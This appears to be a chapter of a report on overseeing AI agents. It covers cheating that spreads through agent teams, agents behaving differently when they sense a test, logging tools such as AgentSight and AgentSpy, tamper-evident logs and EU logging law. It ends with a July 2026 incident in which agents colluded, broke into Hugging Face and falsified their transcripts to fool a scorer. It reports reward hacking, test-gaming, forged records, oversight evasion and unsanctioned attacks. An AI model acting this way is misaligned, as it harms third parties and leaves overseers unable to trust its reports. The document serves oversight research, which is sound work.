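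In other experiments the agents belonged to teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, but when it contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of those who saw it did the same. A tester who measured only single agents would have found a fairly low rate of cheating and had no warning that it could rise this much in a team.

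A team also has more chances to produce the first cheat. If each of 16 agents independently cheats 7% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. When the other agents can see that cheat, the team may behave quite differently from any member on its own.

Catching cheats did not fully stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected attempts stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. One explanation is that agents could learn how to cheat from the file, even without a sign of approval. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours without any labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

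The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so we don't know how often cheating spreads through teams in ordinary use.

Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. The inspectors could easily add this to the shop's acceptance test by putting a bad repair in the shared record, marking it as accepted in some runs and rejected in others, and comparing the results. They could also test the effect of an honest warning. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

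### When the agent recognises the test

Overseers test an agent to predict what it will do in real work. Evaluation awareness undermines that prediction if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Running more tests does not help, because three thousand clean runs can strongly support a claim about how the agent behaves in tests and still provide little evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

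peralice's figures show how large the difference could be. In one trap task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Suppose an agent cheats in 7% of the situations it takes for tests and 34% of the others, and that it takes one real job in ten for a test. Its rate in real use would be 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34%, or about 31%, more than four times what an obvious test would show.

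Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

This does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. It may have considered that it was in a test without believing it, and even if it did believe it, it may have done what it would have done anyway. We would also need to know how often Mythos 5.2 considers the same possibility during real work. If it does so nearly as often, tests and real use differ little in this respect.

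Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. The company used evidence from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced a particular choice, and found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need the direction and size of the change to know how far to trust the test.

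Overseers can disagree about why a model did well in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests by both AISI and Anthropic. The two organisations disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

Bad results are easier to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack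 would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice, since a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated can harm them.

### More realistic tests and records of real use

An obvious response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The shop could use old bug reports from its own staff, keep its usual files and delays, and fill the customer database with invented people. This would also help with an agent that doesn't notice it is being tested, because the test would cover the conditions in which the agent will work.

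Realistic tests are risky when they include real connections, as the July incident showed. AISI avoided this risk when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the entire exercise, so no action could reach the outside world. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, language models simulating a computer network may make mistakes that a capable agent can spot. A sealed copy of a real system seems a good compromise when the tester can afford to build one.

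Comparing a test's results with what the same model does in use is a better check of the test's realism than inspecting it, which can't prove that it is realistic enough. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made this comparison at OpenAI for long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared success rates in safety tests with those in comparable decisions from real use.

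All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well for an audience. Hsu and Arnesen think the models' beliefs about the purpose of a test may explain this result. The gaps were largest in models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

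This may also fit peralice's result, although the two seem to conflict. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, so it revealed something about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. Both findings suggest that testers should record what an agent thinks a test is for, not only whether it suspects one.

The OpenAI comparison is reassuring about those six models on those kinds of decision, and OpenAI says it has begun to track the gap directly. But it would be unwise to assume that every test errs on the side of caution. A small gap in common decisions is also weak evidence about rare ones, which may not appear in the records at all.

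Comparison with real use is possible only once the agent is deployed, so it can correct a test but can't replace one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. The shop could do a modest version of this by sampling real repairs each month and judging them by the same standard as the test runs, provided it has recorded how the agent made each repair.

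## Recording what an agent did

To judge a month of repairs, the shop needs to know how the agent made them. A log is a time-ordered record of events. Observability is how much of a system's state and behavior people can work out from the signals it gives off. A long log doesn't guarantee observability, because thousands of entries can still omit the fact an overseer needs.

The term "observable" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over a limited time are enough to calculate its whole internal state. For a train moving along a track at constant speed, the state is its position and speed. If a sensor measures position, two readings taken a second apart, say 100 m and 130 m, also give the speed, 30 m per second. If the sensor measures only speed, every reading is 30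 m per second, and no number of readings is enough to calculate the train's position.

An agent's log can be accurate and still omit what an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but it omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. Without those events, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the check or found a way around it.

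Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant log entries contains, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. For example, if no entry records approvals, an auditor can't use the log to check a rule that a person must approve every refund, however many refunds it lists.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not explain why it took them. If the shop's agent changes the expected total in a test from $27 to $30, the log shows the edit but not whether the agent mistook $27 for a typing error or made the change so that the faulty program would pass.

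### Four records of one installation

Suppose the agent needs to round prices to the nearest cent, so it installs a package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public collection. Many packages run a setup script during installation. In this invented case, somebody has tampered with the script so that it copies the shop's customer file to a public website. Four layers of record could show part of what happened:

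| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent installed a package to round prices | Anything the agent did not notice or mention |
| Tool calls | The install command, its output and a code for success | What the setup script did |
| System calls and network traffic | The script opened the customer file and contacted an unfamiliar website | The reason, and what happened to the data afterwards |
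| Effects in outside systems | The customer file is on a public website | How it got there, and any copies nobody has found |

The agent's own account is the easiest layer to read and the only one that includes a reason for the agent's actions. In this case the account is honest but doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know about the leak. Agents can also give false accounts, and some providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form.

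Tool calls are more reliable evidence of what the agent started, but they record nothing smaller than a whole command or piece of code. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find made-up references in a bibliography. The transcript shows one piece of code that looked up seven titles, while a lower-level record shows that this code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times.

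That lower level consists of system calls. A program can't open a file, start another program or contact another computer directly, so it makes a request to the operating system, and each request is a system call. The tampered script would make at least three that matter:

1. It starts a program that can upload files.
2. That program opens the customer file.
3. It connects to the public website.

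A network log records these calls whether the agent made them itself or a script made them without its knowledge. But the traffic is normally encrypted, so the log shows where the data went and roughly how much there was, but not its contents. The log is even less informative when an agent works through a website. If an agent changes a flight booking, its computer may record only a connection to the airline.

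The shop therefore also needs records from the outside systems an agent can affect. Bühler and colleagues recount two cases OpenAI has disclosed since September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own computer but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, agents had instructions to use only local files, but a fault prevented them from reading one another's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

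System call logs would have shown the connections in both cases, but only the hosting sites could show whether the files were still public and whether anyone else had downloaded them.

### AgentSight

An overseer who has several of these layers still has to connect them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that links what the model wrote to what the computer then did. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in four steps:

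1. It captures the messages between the agent and its model. These travel in encrypted form, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's computer, at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them.
2. It records system events caused by the agent and by every program that the agent starts, directly or indirectly.
3. It links the two streams. It looks for events in programs descended from the agent, events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and names or addresses that appear in both a reply and a system call.
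4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated purpose.

In the package example, the model's reply would mention the package but not the customer file. AgentSight could still connect the file to the agent, because the agent started the installer, which started the script. The second model would then have good reason to flag the file access, since rounding prices should not require customer records.

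Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden instruction to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, the tool detected an agent repeating a web search with the same mistake. In the third, it monitored six agents developing software together and showed that they were delaying each other by locking files.

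These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead a model acting as judge.

AgentSight slowed the agent only slightly, by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% to 4.9%. These figures measure running time and don't include the price of the second model's analysis. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its cost and delay are a challenge.

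### AgentSpy

AgentSpy, a tool by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. It records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and of every program the agent starts. Once the run is over, it applies fixed rules to the record instead of using a second model, so the same record always produces the same result.

AgentSpy treats obligations differently from prohibitions. An agent might be obliged, for example, to follow guidance that developers supplied with the task. It can do this at any point, so nobody can tell that it has failed until the run ends, and there may be several acceptable ways to succeed. AgentSpy therefore reports a score, such as the share of the guidance files the agent used, and leaves the judgement to a person.

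A prohibition might be that the agent must never open a private key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. One system call is enough to break it, so AgentSpy raises an alert. Its prohibitions cover four kinds of action:

- reading passwords, keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted places, or gaining extra privileges
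- contacting computers that are not on an approved list

AgentSpy also measures how much repeated runs of a task resemble each other. For each run, it calculates the share of connections that went to each outside computer. If aᵣ and bᵣ are the shares that went to computer r in runs a and b, the similarity is:

Σ min(aᵣ, bᵣ) / Σ max(aᵣ, bᵣ)

Suppose one repair sends 80% of its connections to the package collection and 20% to the shop's test server. Another sends 50% to the package collection and 50% to a file-sharing site. The smaller shares for each destination add up to 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, and the larger ones to 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a similarity of one third. AgentSpy makes the same calculation for commands and files and averages the three results. The shop can use low scores to decide which runs to look at first, though a low score doesn't show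 that anything is wrong.

Bühler and colleagues tested this measure with three models on 77 tasks, running each task three times. In 92.2% of comparisons, the runs in a set were more similar when they all came from one task than when the set included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test because they paired each task with the one whose guidance was least like its own. An unusual way of reaching the same goal would be harder to detect.

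A second result, more useful to an overseer, concerns the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the ordinary tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on those runs and flagged 16 combinations (18%) for activity unrelated to the task. In six of the 16, the agent had read the files used to grade its work. The researchers also flagged 15 combinations (17%) in which the agent had reached the result without some or all of the guidance, including two in which it had taken the answer from a solution supplied with the benchmark.

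Some of the unrelated activity was harmless. One flagged agent had searched the web while checking references, which many people would consider sensible. But an agent's test result is much less informative if the agent has read its own grading files, and the tests did not show that this had happened.

Bühler and colleagues tested the security rules with five attacks in which a malicious instruction directs the agent to run a harmful script. For each attack, they ran the task five times with the instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no alarm in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out an attack, although that result is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

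AgentSpy's overall detection rate was 78%. It caught every completed theft of data, destruction of files, denial of service and installation of malware, but missed all four completed backdoors. The backdoor script added a malicious address to a software project's settings, so that the agent might later send the project's code there. This broke none of AgentSpy's rules, because the change stayed inside the workspace and the agent contacted nobody. A rule against adding new addresses would have caught the backdoors.

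Bühler and colleagues ran 12 tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without, and found no significant slowdown. Running times varied so much that only a large effect would have been detectable. In one security task the median time was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, and even that difference could have been due to chance. The overhead is probably small, but neither these results nor Zheng and colleagues' figures for similar tools, which come from only three runs per condition, are precise enough to confirm it.

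AgentSight's second model could flag a suspicious sequence that no rule covers, but it might judge the same sequence differently next time. AgentSpy's rules are consistent but cover only a limited set of harms. The shop could use fixed rules for the customer file and other things it can name, and use a model to check the rest of the record for anything that seems out of place.

### Protecting a log from later changes

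A detailed record is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it. A hash-chained log makes later changes visible. It relies on a hash function H, which calculates a fingerprint of any piece of data. For each new entry eᵢ, the logging software joins the previous fingerprint to the entry and calculates a new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. Suppose the log has three entries: the agent opened the pricing program, copied the customer file to a public website, and ran the tests. Someone later changes the second entry to say that the agent copied a test file to a backup disk. The second fingerprint no longer matches its entry. The person can replace that fingerprint too, but the third one depends on it and will then no longer match.

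Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint after changing an entry. The shop can catch this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside, whose copy would no longer match. The logging software can also sign entries with a secret key, so that outsiders can check them and nobody without the key can forge them. Nian and colleagues rank logs by their protection against tampering, from unprotected logs, through logs that only accept additions and hash-chained logs, to signed ones.

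*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call. Software between the agent and its tools records the tool, the time, and fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, and a separate service signs the receipt. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for something it didn't do.

Such protection adds too little delay to justify going without it. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

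But a hash chain can't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or restore an event that nobody recorded. If the software records that an installation sent no files anywhere, the chain preserves that entry whether or not it is true. In the package example, a signed receipt for the tool call would prove that the agent ran the install command and that the command reported success, but it wouldn't show that the customer file ended up on a public website.

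### What developers make public

Little direct evidence shows how good agents' records are in practice. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects by a program that read the code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

They argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a project can have unsafe tools and still keep a good log of how the agent used them. The scanner placed only 134 of its findings in its highest confidence category. The scan is a reason to check a project's records before relying on them, but it doesn't measure how bad those records are.

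Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, come closer to the question. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each, they noted how clearly a reader could make out the controls around the agent:

| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
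|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Ways to undo or repair harm | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the control did not apply to one document. Many ratings were partial. Most documents mentioned human review or a way to reverse mistakes, but didn't explain when the review took place or which mistakes the agent's operator could reverse. The only clear account of how people can challenge an action came from general work on AI design and did not describe a particular agent.

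One person did the main coding, and no second coder checked it independently. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed documents, and they stress that developers may have controls they haven't described publicly. Many of the papers were also written for other purposes. For example, a paper about how well an agent writes software would obviously describe the agent's actions, but would have little need to describe an appeals process. The figures are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can learn than of what developers have built.

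The imbalance still matters, because a trace alone doesn't help the people an agent has harmed. If the shop's agent breaks the discount, its engineers may be able to find the exact run responsible in the log. A customer who paid too much can't see that log, and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that links the engineers' detailed record to a simpler one for the people affected.

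### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act will make logging a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
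- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The article specifies exactly what logs must contain for only one kind of system, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, which is hard for strategies that nobody has anticipated.

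Providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page applies this minimum to logs under the provider's control, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, require otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, under Article 26(6). Six months may be too short if a strategy goes unnoticed for longer than that. If an annual review uncovers a pricing trick from eight months earlier, the log needed to explain it may be gone.

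None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The shop's pricing agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have to secure the agent's logs by contract.

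Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

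CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European logging standard, went out for comment in May 2026. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for further help. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft. The European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. This would be a sensible requirement for agents, because a provider that discovers a new strategy could then log the events that would reveal it next time.

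*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy the law when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. Article 12 doesn't clearly require records of this, so the legal argument may go too far. But the usual logs are still not enough in practice. If a person approved the agent's repair, the shop needs to know what that person saw before approving it.

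### Privacy, cost and volume

The main objection to detailed records is that they contain other people's confidential information. AgentSight reads the messages between the agent and its model, which could include passwords, customer records and anything an employee typed. Shi and DiFranzo warn that logging can become surveillance of workers and users without making it easier for them to get a mistake corrected. They recommend collecting records for a stated purpose, limiting who can see them and for how long, and extracting only what a particular dispute requires.

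Privacy can also conflict with hash chains. If the shop deletes a customer's details from an old entry, every later fingerprint fails, just as it would after tampering. The shop can instead store personal details separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain, much as Gupta's receipts do with inputs and outputs, so that deleting the details leaves the chain intact. Short items such as phone numbers need a random value added before fingerprinting, because otherwise someone could recover them by trying every possible number.

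The volume of events is the harder problem. If the agent makes 100 repairs a day and each produces 500 system events, about as many as AgentSight captured in its first case, one day's log will contain 50,000 events. An employee who spent two seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to read it. Even after merging, 3,153 events remained in the case with six agents.

Software therefore has to discard or summarise most of the record, which can easily remove the evidence of a strategy that nobody expected. AgentSpy leaves out very frequent calls, such as repeated reads and writes to an open file. It still records that the agent opened the file, so an investigator can see which file the agent used but not each change it made. That seems reasonable for most files, though the shop might want to save a copy of its pricing program before and after every run.

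The shop could keep full records for a few weeks and summaries for longer, and save the full record of any run that led to a complaint or an alert. It should also save the full records of the repairs it samples each month, because complaints and alerts mostly point to problems someone has already noticed.

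## Whether the record of an agent's actions can be trusted

Suppose a customer complains about a price, and the shop opens the transcript of the repair that caused it. The transcript shows that the agent ran all the price tests and they passed. Before relying on this, the shop needs to know whether the record is unaltered, complete, and independent of the agent.

A record has integrity if its entries were true when the software wrote them and nobody has changed them since. It is complete if it contains every event that matters to the question. It is independent if the agent can affect the entries only by taking the actions they record.

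A record that the agent controls may still be accurate, but nobody can tell this from the record alone. Hash-chaining the log reveals only changes made after an entry was written, so it can't show whether the entry was accurate in the first place.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested all three properties, because some of the agents involved tried to falsify the records of their own work.

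### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

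From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package store. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the store to leave a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

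Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they began to look for ways to fool the scorer and for information about how it worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on the site would show how the scorer graded them. On July 11, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

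Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons that remain unclear. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on July 20, while investigating an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

Early accounts of the attack, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR later had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Nobody had time to check these classifications carefully, but they are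 consistent with the agents already being able to produce the flags.

### Measuring what was missing

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to investigate the incident. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and from a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of about 5,900 files, which the agents had split because the board limited entry length.

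The investigators had two records of the same events, so they could use the board to measure how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out the file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they could identify the agent but not the action, and they couldn't trace the last one at all.

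METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The random sample of 100 messages alone supports slightly more cautious figures. Known agents sent 99 of the messages, so their true share could be as low as about 94.5%, with 95% confidence. A known action was found for 93, which puts the true share of such messages between about 86% and 97%.

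Much of the missing activity was lost when an agent's computer reset to an earlier state, which wiped the most recent part of its transcript. Other transcripts ended too early. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

The same method had exposed a much larger gap during the second visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and they could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had, which it had selected with a simple search for the board's name. Without the board for comparison, the investigators might easily have mistaken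 285 very long transcripts for a full account.

This check can't find agents that never used the board, because both the sample and the final search started from it. The investigators also found agents communicating elsewhere, including through Hugging Face, but they believe these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which agent had done something first. The investigators estimated the times from commands that happened to show the agent the date and time. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 10:10, assuming the steps took equal time. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to recover them. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about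 nine hours. The test was also easier than the real problem, because known times tend to cluster.

### False entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript did not match what the computer had done. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, such as one in which a command appeared to have printed a different word from the one it should have. They found no transcript in which an agent had used false entries to fake a whole solution.

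The 7% figure counts transcripts with at least one false entry, so the share of entries that were false is far smaller. But 7% is also a minimum, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and a successful falsification might leave nothing in the transcript to find. METR argues that agents would probably not have gone from crude tests to undetectable forgery without leaving intermediate cases, and it looked for such cases and found none. This is a good argument about agents that were still developing the method that week, but it would be much weaker for agents that had learned the method earlier.

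OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors used a different record from the one the investigators received.

Many agents also wanted to remove old entries, especially ones showing that they had seen the flag too early. Some edited log files on their own computers, but this did not change the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The investigators found no case up to July 13 in which an agent had changed an old entry. The transcripts were therefore only partly independent of the agents, since some agents could influence new entries but apparently couldn't alter old ones.

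The copy of the message board is less reliable evidence. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board and could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change much, because they had little reason to and all the earlier attempts METR saw had failed.

The agents had trouble trusting the board too, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with secret keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave it no protection.

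The best independent evidence came from Hugging Face, which had its own records of the attack. According to The Decoder, it used them to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. Neither company had relied on the other's records, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

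### One record for grading and auditing

The agents falsified their transcripts because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine how they got the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they had worked out in the first few hours.

Grading a record can create a reason to falsify it. Suppose an agent is given an impossible task and obtains the flag improperly. If the scorer reads the transcript, an honest transcript scores 0. A false one that fools the scorer one time in five scores 0.2 on average, so the agent can expect a higher score by falsifying the transcript. If the scorer checks only the flag, an honest transcript scores 1, and falsifying it can't raise the score. Using a scorer that reads transcripts during training would also reinforce the successful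 falsifications.

Overseers who grade only an agent's results reward shortcuts, but once the reward depends on the agent's transcript, an engineer who later investigates a complaint has less reason to trust the transcript.

The agents seem to have been writing for automatic graders rather than human investigators. METR and OpenAI both found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive people at OpenAI, although some agents gave harmless-looking descriptions to malicious files and code at Hugging Face. But a false entry written for a grader misleads a human auditor just as well.

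The agents showed no similar interest in falsifying their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Many openly discussed their plans to cheat in it. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that it doesn't affect their score. They may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If the first explanation is right, developers have a good reason to leave at least one record ungraded.

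The shop could grade the agent from its transcript and audit it from a separate log of system calls and file changes. Comparing the two for a sample of repairs could expose false entries in the transcript. But this separation would be hard to maintain. If the supplier retrains the agent on cases of cheating that the audits uncover, the audit log affects the reward, and the agent has a reason to falsify that log too. The shop therefore also needs to keep the audit log where the agent can't reach it.

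For security in general, OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, and warns that models may attack the controls themselves. A second log gives little protection if it is kept on the same computer and under the same administrator account as the first.

### AI models as investigators

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process). Even at two million tokens each, the transcripts would total about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

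The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of this reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a summary. The investigators checked what they could of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

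Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls altogether. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

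The AI analysts could also be too sympathetic to the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was. One of its reasons was that the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

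Using GPT-5.6 Sol was also awkward because the same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. A model that had joined other agents in activity it had recognized as out of bounds might hide their misconduct when reviewing their transcripts. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident they would have noticed one.

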